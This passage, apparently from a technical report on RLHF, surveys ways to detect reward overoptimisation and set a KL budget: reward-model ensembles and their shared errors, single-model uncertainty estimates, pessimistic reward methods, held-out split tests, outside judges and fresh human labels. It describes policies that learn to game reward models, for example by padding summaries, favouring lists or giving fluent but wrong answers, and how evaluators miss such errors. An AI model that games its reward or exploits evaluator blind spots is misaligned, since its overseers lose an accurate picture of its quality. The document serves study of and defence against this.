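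Best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, caused no overoptimisation when responses were selected by the minimum or variance-penalised score. Selecting by the mean score led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three methods achieved higher final gold scores than a single reward model did on average, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

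PPO went much further from the starting policy. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum or variance-penalised score reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold reward.

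These results suggest that a conservative ensemble makes the exact KL budget matter less. They don't show where to set the budget, because Coste and colleagues chose the KL coefficient for each method by its final gold score. They also used gold scores to find that λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, although most reasonable values did well. A team also can't copy the KL distances from their PPO plots, because Coste and colleagues estimated them with k2, which is biased.

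Their λ does not carry over to the stopping curve either, because it multiplies the variance. If a team doubles all its scores, the mean and the standard deviation double but the variance quadruples, so the same λ penalises disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem.

A team that optimises the combined score should not expect to be able to use the same ensemble to decide when to stop. When PPO optimised the mean, the variance between members almost tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. When PPO optimised the variance-penalised score with λ = 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. The optimiser had learned to avoid responses on which the members disagreed, leaving both responses they all judge correctly and responses they all overrate. A nearly flat disagreement curve is then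 an effect of the training reward and provides little evidence about quality. A team that wants to use this curve to decide when to stop should keep disagreement out of the reward.

### How different the models need to be

Reward models that look interchangeable on ordinary test data can differ a lot after optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with five random seeds per size. They then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles faithfully. On the Reddit task, the 25 largest models predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

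The researchers used one reward model to pick the best of n responses and scored the winners with the others. Models from the same pretraining run as the first gave the winners much higher scores than models from other runs did. For both tasks with human preferences, two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses agreed less and less, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs.

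Some of this disagreement is therefore the signal that the stopping curve needs, and varying only the fine-tuning seed misses much of it. Ensembles of five models showed the same difference. In best-of-n on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time. Using five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different runs raised it to 90%. With reinforcement learning, gold reward fell most often for single models. It also fell in many cases for ensembles from one pretraining run, but for ensembles from different runs it fell only when the reward models were the smallest size.

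The gold standard for those figures was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on that data, more of the reinforcement learning runs got worse as KL increased. The T5 evaluator had apparently shared some of the reward models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues are therefore less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, whose gold standard was a reward model.

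Most teams can't afford to pretrain a language model five times. Starting from different companies' open models is cheaper, but these models learn from overlapping text and may differ more in quality than in the mistakes they make. The usual approach, which is to train several reward models from one pretrained model using different random seeds, has a poor record of detecting error. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested it in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predicted preference probabilities as the truth. They then drew labels from those probabilities for a subset of the data, trained an ensemble on those labels, and checked whether its members disagreed most on the comparisons where the ensemble was most wrong.

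The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42. Even at its highest, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Giving each member a different random half of the data did not help significantly. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model, and guessed that good estimates might need thousands of members.

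This test used individual comparisons from a fixed dataset, with no optimisation. Average disagreement over thousands of a checkpoint's responses could track average error better, because errors peculiar to one response would cancel, though errors that the reward models share would not.

### Mistakes that all the models make

Eisenstein and colleagues found that even reward models from five different pretraining runs shared several mistakes. About 8% of the responses in the assistant data were lists, and the data showed no preference for or against them. Reinforcement learning raised that share to about half for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. On the Reddit task, the ensemble's summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. The preference data slightly favoured longer summaries, and optimisation amplified this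 far beyond anything in the data. On the news task, where the reward was factual accuracy, summaries got shorter and lost their numbers.

Every member scored these responses highly, so the mean rose and their disagreement could not be used to detect the problem. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data. But far from that data, members with similar training can all wrongly extend the same trend.

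A simple calculation shows how large the blind spot can be. Suppose that each of k reward models has an error with variance 1 and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of their mean then has a standard deviation of

√(1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ)

while the typical disagreement between them is √(1 − ρ). With k = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the error of the mean is √0.68, or 0.82, and the disagreement is √0.4, or 0.63. The last column of the table divides the first figure by the second, which gives the λ that would turn disagreement into one standard deviation of error.

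| Correlation ρ | Error of the mean | Disagreement | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | none |

For a fixed amount of error per model, disagreement is largest when the mean is most accurate. As the correlation ρ between the models' errors approaches 1, disagreement disappears but the error remains. Adding models barely helps. At ρ = 0.6, five models are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number would only reduce the error of the mean from 0.82 to 0.77 times that of a single model.

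A constant λ would work if optimisation increased every model's error by the same factor and left the correlation unchanged, because disagreement would then rise in proportion to error. But the correlation can change as the policy moves towards responses that all the models overrate. It can also differ between a rehearsal and the real run. A rehearsal misses errors that the gold model shares with the reward models, so the resulting λ is likely to be too small, which makes the budget too large.

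Optimising the mean makes disagreement even less informative. If the errors are normally distributed and follow the pattern in the table, the models' average error on a response is independent of how much they disagree about it. Best-of-n on the mean score then picks responses with larger average errors as n grows, while the expected disagreement stays at 0.63. The variance did rise in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, so real errors evidently depend on the kind of response. But the error that the models share can grow without any rise in disagreement.

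Using only one of the models as the reward avoids part of this problem. With ρ = 0.6, when this model overrates a response by 2, the others overrate it by 1.2 on average, so their scores differ by 0.8. This gap doesn't reveal the shared error of 1.2. A second model trained on held-out data can also expose such a gap, but not the error it shares with the first.

### What scores alone cannot reveal

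Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores can recover the shared part of the error. Suppose that five reward models each give lists half a point more than otherwise equal responses. Lists might really be half a point better, or all five models might overrate them. Both cases produce the same scores, and therefore the same disagreement and S at every checkpoint. Formally, one can add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract it from every model's error without changing the scores. Only outside evidence about quality, or an assumption about the errors, can distinguish the two cases.

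Their analysis splits the models' errors into the average error and each model's deviation from it. Averaging the scores removes the deviations but keeps the average error, which is the part the optimiser can exploit. Disagreement measures only the deviations, so the mean score can be reliable or badly wrong whether disagreement is high or low.

Afrin and Shihab also work out how much harm the average error can do when someone draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. They assume that the average error has sub-Gaussian tails with a variance parameter v. Leaving aside any constant error for the whole prompt, the expected overstatement of the chosen response's quality is at most

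√(2v log n)

The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the n responses, is at most twice that. With v = 0.68 and n = 1,000 (5.9 nats), the first limit is 3.1 and the limit on the loss is 6.1, in units of one model's typical error. With uncorrelated errors, v is 0.2 and the limits fall to 1.7 and 3.3. More diverse models therefore give lower limits at the same n.

The guarantee does not show where to stop optimising. Its limit on overstatement grows roughly in proportion to d, as does proxy reward in many runs, so subtracting one from the other gives a line with no peak. The guarantee is also weak for reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that use earlier scores to choose later responses, but only if the same bound on the error holds given all the search's earlier results. They warn that this condition can fail when a policy and its evaluators change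 together during training.

To estimate v, a team needs outside scores, and noise in those scores raises the estimate just as shared error would. If the true variance of the average error is 0.68 and the trusted ratings have independent noise with variance 0.5, the estimate is 1.18, while the disagreement between the models stays the same. The team can correct this with two independent sets of ratings. For each response, it calculates the models' average error against each set, subtracts that set's mean error across responses, and multiplies the two results. It then averages the products across responses. The noise cancels on average, leaving 0.68. In simulations with normally distributed errors, this estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true variance at every noise level tested.

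Doing the same on a real task takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab used 80 school mathematics problems with known answers to compute an upper limit on v that holds with a stated probability. The limit was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimated that a useful limit would require around 100,000 pairs of responses.

They also compared ways of combining five reward models on 120 other mathematics problems, with up to 32 responses per problem. The ensemble's choices were correct more often than those of single models, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Its scores also overstated the quality of the chosen responses less. Penalising disagreement gave no clear gain over the plain mean, with 10.8% of the chosen answers correct with the penalty and 10.0% without. This was a small test under light optimisation, because the model that wrote the responses solved only 3%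 of the problems and choosing the best of 32 responses amounts to only 2.5 nats of optimisation.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Running five large reward models at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, and several groups have looked for substitutes that need less. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), one option is a shared network with several output layers. Another is LoRA, which gives each member a small set of extra weights on top of a common model, and one comparison found this more effective against reward hacking. A third option averages the parameters of several reward models. This may be more reliable, but it produces a single model, so there is no disagreement to measure. The members in all three options start from the same pretrained model, and ensembles of that kind did worse in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

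Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Before it outputs a score, a reward model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Its last layer multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. The method assumes that the embedding is good and that the error lies mainly in the weights, which the model learned from a limited set of comparisons. It estimates the uncertainty of a score as

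U(y) = b · √( e(y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(y) )

where e(y) is the embedding of response y, b is a constant, and M adds up the products of the training embeddings with themselves, plus a small constant on the diagonal. If the training data contain many responses with similar embeddings, U is small.

Suppose the embeddings have two features, the constant on the diagonal is 1, and the training data contain 100 responses with only the first feature and four with only the second. The uncertainty is then b/√101, or about 0.10b, for a new response with only the first feature, and b/√5, or about 0.45b, for one with only the second.

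The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. In practice, the more worrying assumption is that the embedding separates good responses from bad ones. If the embedding represents padded and informative answers similarly, a padded answer resembles the training data and gets a low uncertainty estimate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model. They set the KL penalty to zero to provoke overoptimisation and compared each uncertainty estimate with the gap between proxy and gold reward during PPO. The table gives the correlations.

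| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B reward model | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three 7B reward models | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Three 3B reward models | 0.79 | −0.59 |

With the three smaller models, disagreement on the summaries tended to fall as the gap widened. Using five models of that size did not fix this. A stopping curve from that ensemble would have been falsely reassuring, so using small reward models to save money is risky.

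The high correlations do not show that the uncertainty estimate provides any information about the gap beyond what KL provides. Both the estimate and the gap grew during training, and any quantity that grows steadily, including KL, would correlate strongly with the gap. A better test would compare checkpoints or runs at equal KL to see whether those with higher uncertainty have larger gaps.

Zhang and colleagues mainly used their estimate in a training method, AdvPO. It searches a range around the reward model's learned last-layer weights for those that are worst for the policy as a whole, then improves the policy under them. Penalising each response separately is more pessimistic, because each response is scored under its own worst-case weights, even when no single set of weights would be that bad for all of them. On 100 Reddit posts, evaluators preferred AdvPO's summary for 75 and PPO's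 for 18. The result was closer on 200 dialogue prompts, where they preferred AdvPO's response for 31% and PPO's for 20%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and people decided those where its answer changed with the order of the two responses.

For these runs, the researchers picked AdvPO checkpoints that had a high reward on held-out prompts and no continuous rise in uncertainty. This comes close to a disagreement stopping rule, but they did not give a threshold for a continuous rise, and comparing finished policies does not measure stopping regret. They also tried four widths for the range around the learned weights and kept the best one that stabilised uncertainty while giving a high held-out reward. This avoids using gold scores, but the held-out reward comes from the reward model, whose errors are the reason for caution.

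### Methods said to make a KL budget unnecessary

Some researchers argue that a sufficiently pessimistic reward model removes the need to limit KL at all. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose a method called PET, which adds a step between training the reward model and optimising the policy. PET repeatedly draws several responses from a base policy, picks the one with the highest proxy reward, and lowers its score relative to a reference response. At the same time it keeps the reward model's predictions close to the preference data. More precisely, it minimises

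(score of best-of-n responses − score of reference responses) + β · prediction loss

PET lowers high scores that the comparisons don't support, because doing so barely increases the prediction loss. It keeps a score high if lowering it would make the predictions worse, which happens when the comparisons support the score. PET therefore protects against errors where the data don't determine the score, but not against a systematic bias in the labels, because the data support that bias.

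On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the adjusted reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the original model. PPO using the adjusted model and no KL penalty reached a high KL but still performed as well as or better than several established methods. The conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the adjusted model also had little bias towards long responses.

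These results are good evidence that high KL need not mean poor quality, but weaker evidence that a team can do without a budget. The theoretical guarantee compares PET only with best-of-n policies that the preference data cover well, whereas a policy trained by PPO can move beyond them. The team also has to choose β. If β is too large, the reward model is hardly more pessimistic than before, and if it is too small, the model undervalues good responses. Without gold scores, the team cannot tell from a high pessimistic reward whether β was right.

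*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies ensembles to DPO. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. To generate a response, PEPO weights each candidate by a value close to the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it. The full method also adjusts for differences between the policies on each prompt.

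Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Ignoring the adjustment, the weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The combined policy gives A 83% of the time, B 17% of the time and C never, because the first policy never produces C. To sample from the combined policy, PEPO draws a response from one of the two policies and accepts it with a probability equal to its weight divided by that policy's probability. The weights add up to 0.6, so getting an accepted response takes about 1.7 draws on average. When the policies agree less, the weights add up to less and sampling takes longer.

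Barla and colleagues prove that with enough data, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, even if the team doesn't know which model wrote the responses in the data. Earlier methods with similar guarantees needed to know that model or have one close to it. The proof covers only the tabular case, with finitely many prompts and responses and no generalisation from one response to another. It therefore leaves out how language models extend trends from familiar responses to unfamiliar ones, which is how ensembles come to share errors. In practice, all L policies also start from the same pretrained model. PEPO improved on DPO for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, which suggests it is useful beyond the tabular case.

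PEPO also still limits KL, through a penalty whose coefficient the team chooses. The team must choose L too, which mattered more in the experiments than the other new settings. According to the theory, L should be the smallest value that makes the ensemble pessimistic enough, and finding that value requires some independent measure of quality.

Lambert observes that many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in research and then disappeared from the next generation of models. A team trying PET or PEPO therefore has reason to keep measuring KL, because it will need a KL budget again if it later abandons the method.

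## Held-out comparisons and a second reward model

Measuring disagreement only compares reward models with each other. A team can check its reward model against human judgement, without paying for new labels, by keeping part of its preference data out of training. It can measure how often the reward model agrees with the annotators on these held-out comparisons, or train a second reward model on them and use it to score the policy. The agreement rate describes the reward model near the reference policy and is a poor guide to its behaviour at the KL budget. The second model can score a policy at any distance from the reference policy, but it may share the first model's mistakes.

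### Why held-out accuracy runs out after a few nats

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response that the annotator preferred. Random guessing gives 50%. The responses usually come from the reference policy or similar models, so accuracy mostly reflects text that those models commonly write. Optimisation shifts the policy towards text that they rarely write, where the reward model may be much less accurate.

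Importance weighting is the standard correction for such a shift. Each labelled response y gets the weight

w(y) = π(y) / π₀(y)

so a response that the trained policy writes ten times as often as the reference policy counts ten times. The weighted average of the reward model's error then estimates its average error on the trained policy's responses. As the two policies move apart, however, a handful of responses come to carry nearly all the weight.

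The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision, and *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) defines it as N/(1 + χ²) for N responses. Since 1 + χ² is never below exp(KL), N responses from the reference policy are worth at most

N · exp(−K)

responses from a policy at a KL divergence of K nats. The table applies this to 10,000 labelled responses. The last column gives the effective sample size for best-of-n, whose χ² is known exactly.

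| KL (nats) | Upper limit for any policy | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,353 | 1,022 |
| 4 | 183 | 135 |
| 6 | 25 | 18 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Estimates of accuracy become unreliable even sooner because accuracy is measured on pairs of responses. If both responses in a pair have to represent the trained policy, the pair's weight is the product of their two weights, and the KL doubles. The effective sample size of 10,000 comparisons is then at most 25 when the KL for a single response is 3 nats, and at most 0.06 when it is 6 nats.

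Collecting more labels from the reference policy barely extends the range. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that about exp(K) samples are necessary and sufficient when log w stays close to its average under the trained policy. That is about 22,000 labelled responses when K is 10 nats and 3.3 million when it is 15.

The sample may not reveal the problem. People estimate the effective sample size as 1/Σw², with the weights scaled to add up to one, a formula that *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes as a widely used monitor. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular response once in a million times, and the trained policy gives it half the time but otherwise behaves the same way. The KL is 6.2 nats, and a sample of 10,000 reference responses has a 99% chance of missing that response. If it does, all the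 weights in the sample are equal, and the formula returns 10,000, its maximum. The average of the unscaled weights is a better check, since it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5.

A team can at least check its reward model on the highest-scoring comparisons it already has. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models on only those comparisons where both responses scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as the threshold rose. This check needs no new data and shows whether the reward model gets less accurate at the higher scores that optimisation produces. But high-scoring pairs are rare. A policy that produced only the top 1% of reference responses would be just 4.6 nats from the reference policy, yet if the two responses in a pair are independent draws,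 only one pair in 10,000 has both responses in that top 1%.

### How well accuracy predicts the result of optimisation

Accuracy could still be useful if reward models that do well near the reference policy also tend to do well further out. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models trained from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies. They then compared each proxy's accuracy with the gold reward gained by optimising against it, as a share of the gain from optimising against the gold model directly. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty.

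Those correlations are high enough to help a team choose between reward models, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. Gold reward under best-of-n hardly fell as KL increased when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels. With 15% of the labels flipped, it fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first group. A team that knows only the accuracy therefore can't tell whether or where gold reward will peak within its KL range.

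For PPO, the most informative test comparisons pair a response near the top of the gold ranking with one from the middle. For best-of-n, they pair a middling response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which produces more high-ranking responses. Sampling the test responses from the policy's own starting model did not consistently help. Labelling five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67.

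Evidence from human judges is scarcer because each reward model needs its own training run. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to label training data for the same 8-billion-parameter model, trained a copy on each set of labels with DPO, and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers. Across 12,190 votes, the best predictor of a copy's rating was its reward model's accuracy on earlier votes from the same site, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. Four of the nine copies rated level with the original model or slightly below it, and the copy trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters) rated lowest.

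With nine models, a 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 was also the best result among the many metrics the researchers tried. Frick and colleagues caution that DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so a reward model may need different qualities for methods that keep sampling from the current policy. They also found that a reward model's performance on its weaker prompt categories predicted the ratings better than its average performance did. That makes sense if training exploits a reward model where it is weakest.

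Newer benchmarks predict better, but they still predict best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and the reward model usually has to pick one good response out of four. Scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results but were only a helpful signal for PPO. When the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models, PPO performance could drop a lot, however well the reward model scored.

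*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a reason to expect such failures. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses, so its accuracy on other models' responses may be misleading. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports a case from training a chatbot to sound more human. One reward model, which scored replies without the preceding conversation, performed reasonably when tested on its own, but the policy trained against it with reinforcement learning learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored logical consistency.

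### The split test

A second reward model avoids the problem of distance because it can score whatever the trained policy writes. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one, the training model, and periodically scored its responses with the other, the test model. The idea comes from standard practice in machine learning, where practitioners use held-out data to detect when a model has memorised its training set.

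In the run they plotted, the two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, which is a sample count and not a KL budget. After that, the training model gave the higher average score. The caption doesn't give a model size for this run, but a companion plot with several policy sizes used 52-billion-parameter reward models throughout. The researchers limited responses to 32 tokens in these experiments, which left little room for padding, so the scores might diverge sooner with longer responses.

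The full study covered seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It trained policies of every size against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set of runs, and against a reward model of the policy's own size in another. Test models of all seven sizes then scored every policy. In all cases, training and test scores agreed early in training and diverged later, and larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest test model. Larger test models also distinguished more sharply between better and worse policies, which is a reason to make the test model as large as the team can afford.

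Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because the training and test models may fail in the same way. They give an example of an error that both models could easily share. It compares two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing the answer and suggests a web search. The other claims to have searched and gives a fluent answer with subtle errors. Their reward models strongly preferred the second. The researchers suspect this was because the training data lacked similar responses. If so, dividing that data in two would leave the same gap in both halves.

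### Stopping at the gap or at the turn

A team using the split test to set a budget should divide its data by prompt, so that no prompt has comparisons in both halves. It should then score each checkpoint with both models, as with an ensemble, on prompts neither model has seen.

As in an ensemble, the two scores need a common scale. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. Dividing by each model's standard deviation also matters, because otherwise a training reward model whose scores are 20% more spread out would produce a gap between the two scores from the first step. The team then plots both scores against KL rather than training samples.

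Optimisation could stop at either of two points on the plot, where a gap opens between the scores or where the test score starts to fall. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap as the measure of overoptimisation. But regressional Goodhart alone is enough to widen the gap steadily while gold reward keeps rising. The gap measures how much the training model overstates the gain, but the budget depends on whether further optimisation would still improve the policy.

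The turn in the test score is closer to the right quantity, but it comes too late if the models share errors. Take the earlier example in which the training score rises as 1.2d and gold reward follows d − 0.2d², with its peak at 6.25 nats. The training model overstates quality by the difference, 0.2d + 0.2d². Suppose that the test model shares a fraction s of this error, and that its other errors average out because the optimiser never selected for them. Then

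test score = d − 0.2d² + s(0.2d + 0.2d²)

The table compares stopping at the turn with stopping when the gap reaches half a standard deviation. The losses are shares of the best possible gain in gold reward.

| Shared error (s) | Gap reaches 0.5 | Gain lost | Test score turns | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 nats | 29% | 6.25 nats | 0% |
| 25% | 1.9 nats | 20% | 12.25 nats | 16% |
| 50% | 3.2 nats | 8% | 30.25 nats | 144% |

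If the two reward models share no error, the test score starts to fall at exactly the right stopping point, while the gap rule loses more than a quarter of the gain. If they share half their error, the test score keeps rising until the policy is worse than the unoptimised model. If they share all their error, the test score never falls and no gap opens between the two models' scores.

The gap rule does better in this example, but its result depends on the threshold. If the team waits for a gap of one standard deviation, the losses in the three rows fall to 8%, 2% and 1%. The best threshold would be different for other curves, so the team would have to choose one in a rehearsal with a simulated gold model.

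A reasonable approach is to save checkpoints more often and pay for fresh labels when a gap opens between the training and test scores, and to treat the point where the test score starts to fall as an upper limit on the optimisation budget. A test score that keeps rising does not show that the policy is still improving.

It also helps to plot scores for different kinds of prompt separately, because a single average can hide differences between them. At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues found that their policy's scores on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the preference data, while its scores on ordinary requests were still well inside that range. They concluded that they had optimised too far for harmlessness and probably not far enough for helpfulness.

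### The price of half the data

Training on half the comparisons makes the reward model worse, though perhaps by less than one might fear. For their helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, halving D costs about one percentage point. Making up for it would take a reward model about 4.4 times as large. A different dataset gave quite different curves, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The log(pM) rule of Aouad and colleagues would lower the KL budget by log 2, or 0.7 nats, for half the data.

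A team can avoid this loss in its final model by running the split test, noting the KL at which the test score peaks, then training a new reward model on all the data and optimising again up to that KL. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimisation with more comparisons, so the new model's peak probably comes at a higher KL than the half-data model's. This helps offset shared errors, which make the split test's estimate too high. The drawbacks are that no data is left to check the second run and the team has to optimise twice.

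Swapping the roles of the two halves gives a second estimate from the same data, but also requires another run. If the two estimates are 6 and 15 nats, the team learns that its estimate is unreliable, which a single run would not have shown. An unequal split, such as 80% of the data for the training model and 20% for the test model, improves the training model but weakens the test model. With a small dataset, the smaller part may fall below the roughly 2,000 comparisons at which Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance.

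### A judge from another model family

An existing language model can replace the test model as a judge, so the team need not set any data aside. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* shows how to get a curve from a judge's pairwise verdicts. The researchers used GPT-4o in place of human judges to compare the checkpoints of a run with each other, then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates. A team can plot these ratings against KL and look for the point where they start to fall, just as with a test score.

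A judge from a different family than the reward model should share fewer of its errors. The judge should also come from a different family than the policy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model's evaluations drift from human judgement when it both writes and evaluates. The paper also suggests, without testing it, that a policy could exploit the blind spots of a reward model with the same pretraining. However, Malik and colleagues found that PPO works best when the reward model and policy have the same lineage. A team can follow both pieces of advice by using a related model to supply the reward and an unrelated one to check the result.

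Few studies have compared such judges with people after optimisation. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) did so for an agent that writes research reports with citations, though the optimiser changed only the agent's prompt, not its parameters. One of the researchers labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' decisions. Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from an outside model family, agreed with the human labels 91.1% of the time on relevance and 80.0% on factual support. The judge from the original family agreed with the labels no more often, and was more lenient where the two judges differed. On 12 held-out tasks, the measured improvement from optimisation was larger with the outside judge, at 0.129 against 0.069.

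That result is encouraging, but the second agreement figure has a standard error of about six points, and there was only one annotator. The check also covered single claims, whereas a stopping rule needs the average quality of successive checkpoints. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) applies a similar safeguard to image generators. It trains against a program that reads the text in a picture, tests with separate evaluators, and adds human comparisons. Those comparisons also came from a single annotator, one of the paper's researchers. Neither study measures how far from the human peak a team would stop if it followed the held-out evaluator, so the size of the correction for shared errors is still unknown.

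### Choosing among many checkpoints with one model

Bai and colleagues trusted their test model because they trained it on a half of the data that they used for neither the policy nor the training model. The test model becomes less independent each time a team uses it to make a choice. Picking the checkpoint with the highest test score is best-of-n selection among checkpoints instead of responses, so it favours checkpoints that the test model happens to overrate.

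Within a single run, the effect is usually small. Suppose the team scores one response to each of 1,000 prompts at 20 checkpoints near the peak, and scores have a standard deviation of 1. Each checkpoint's average score then has a standard error of 0.032. If the checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest average would overstate that checkpoint's true mean score by 1.87 standard errors on average, or 0.06. In the running example, every checkpoint between 3.8 and 9.3 nats is within 0.06 of the best gold reward. Noise can therefore move the chosen budget by several nats, but this loses only about 5% of the gain. Scoring more prompts would reduce the noise.

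Comparing many runs does more damage because it can favour runs that the test model systematically overrates, and using more prompts does not average out those errors. If a team tries 50 equally good combinations of learning rate, KL penalty and random seed, and the test model's error in a run's average score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner's score will be too high by about 0.45. The team has in effect optimised against the test model by hand, even though the optimiser never had access to it.

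To limit this, a team can fix its stopping rule before looking at the test scores and use the test model only to choose the KL, choosing other settings in a rehearsal. Splitting the comparisons three ways limits it further, with one part for the training model, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for a final check. Each reward model then gets only about a third of the comparisons, and any bias the annotators share remains in all three parts if the split is random.

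## Collecting fresh preference labels at a few checkpoints

A team that can pay for new labels can show people responses from several checkpoints of the trained policy and ask which are better. This measures quality on the responses the policy now produces, without relying on a reward model far from its training data. A few hundred well-chosen comparisons can roughly locate the point in training where annotators like the responses most, which may not be where the responses are actually best.

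### A decline that people could see

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used fresh human comparisons to find the point where further optimisation began to make summaries worse. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on about 47,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then used PPO to train policies against it, each with a different KL penalty, and asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

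Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human preference fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. One of the most heavily optimised policies was at 250 nats.

The penalty coefficient was a poor way to space the measurements. For three policies trained against this reward model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the coefficient multiplied the KL by five. A team should use measured KL to choose which policies to label. It can also use checkpoints from one run instead of separate runs. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts like early stopping, and if that holds here, the checkpoints should give a similar curve.

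Stiennon and colleagues also had people judge best-of-n up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats. At the same average proxy reward, best-of-n and PPO produced summaries of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting policy. A team could therefore find the proxy reward at which best-of-n quality peaks and start by labelling the PPO checkpoints near it. This estimate is too rough to set the budget, because reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n in the experiments with a simulated gold model.

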